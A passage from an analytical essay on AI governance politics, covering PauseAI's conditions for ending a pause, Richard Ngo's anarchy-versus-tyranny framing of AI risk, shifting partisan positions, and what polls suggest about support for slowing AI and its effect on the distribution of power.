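PauseAI campaigners would end their pause only once AI was both safe and under democratic control, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. They demand democratic control to try to keep both i and g low, because it would justify continuing the pause if a few companies or officials were about to benefit. But this demand could also make the pause much longer. People can disagree indefinitely about whether control is democratic enough, and Barnett would expect the danger from governments to grow while they did. The campaign's position makes most sense to someone who thinks that r is high, that nearly every country would join, and that ordinary inspections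 would be enough.

### Anarchy or tyranny?

Richard Ngo's *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) offers a political explanation for some of these differences. Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, based the essay on a talk he gave before the 2024 US election. He argued that technology greatly increases what talented individuals can achieve, while growing bureaucracy makes it harder to get things done.

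People alarmed by what a few individuals can do tend to see AI risk as anarchy, and the natural answer to that is central control. For example, a terrorist might once have needed to be one of the world's best biologists to improve a biological weapon, but might soon need only a chatbot. People alarmed by bureaucracy see AI risk as power concentrated in a few officials, companies or countries, and want to decentralise it. Ngo associated central control with Democrats and the East Coast elite, and decentralisation with Republicans, the West Coast elite and Elon Musk. He leaned towards decentralisation but thought both sides had reasonable points.

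The inequality doesn't include the risk of anarchy. Someone who mainly fears anarchy may accept a larger i and g because a slowdown also keeps dangerous tools away from terrorists. Two people can therefore agree on all four numbers and still disagree about the policy.

Ngo's party labels have fitted less well. One reader replied that the American left was already worried about concentrated power, including large technology companies' influence and the surveillance firm Palantir's ties to security agencies. Ngo agreed about corporate power but thought people inside government would find it hard to oppose the state's growth. In 2026 Sanders, on the left, wanted to stop new data centres, while a Republican administration that resisted guardrails used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. People who fear concentrated power also don't always favour decentralisation. Kokotajlo shares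 that fear and wants governments to ban intelligence explosions.

Ngo looked for a remedy in the US Constitution, which tries to prevent both anarchy and tyranny. He thought that an agency that could simply veto AI models wouldn't be enough, and that the checks on regulators should get stronger as AI becomes more important. He also wanted governments to use AI themselves, perhaps to provide a neutral opinion in political disputes, though he admitted he didn't know what this would look like. In terms of the inequality, he was looking for ways to lower g. He didn't take a position on a pause in the essay, but he isn't an accelerationist. He told another reader that he was writing a criticism of people who had come to support faster AI because of China.

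### What polls can show

In the poll Ibrahim reported, half of US adults wanted a pause on advanced AI. Longterm Wiki puts the figure at about 70% but doesn't explain how the pollsters worded the question. Neither figure shows how many people were thinking about concentrated power and how many about jobs, extinction or something else. To test whether the beliefs in the inequality explain people's views, a survey would have to ask the same people how likely they think extreme concentration is, whom they distrust most, and whether a slowdown would help.

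Pope used an Ipsos poll to predict how regulation would affect power. The poll covered many countries, and people in richer, more Western ones were generally more pessimistic about whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. He inferred that these countries would regulate AI more strictly, and that countries now behind in AI would therefore catch up. He also thought that countries further from building dangerous AI would have less reason to restrict it. He guessed that regulation might, on average, spread power more evenly between countries.

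He made an exception for China, where people were very optimistic about AI and an authoritarian government was already powerful. Strict rules in the West and loose ones in China could shift power away from American companies while strengthening the government Amodei fears most.
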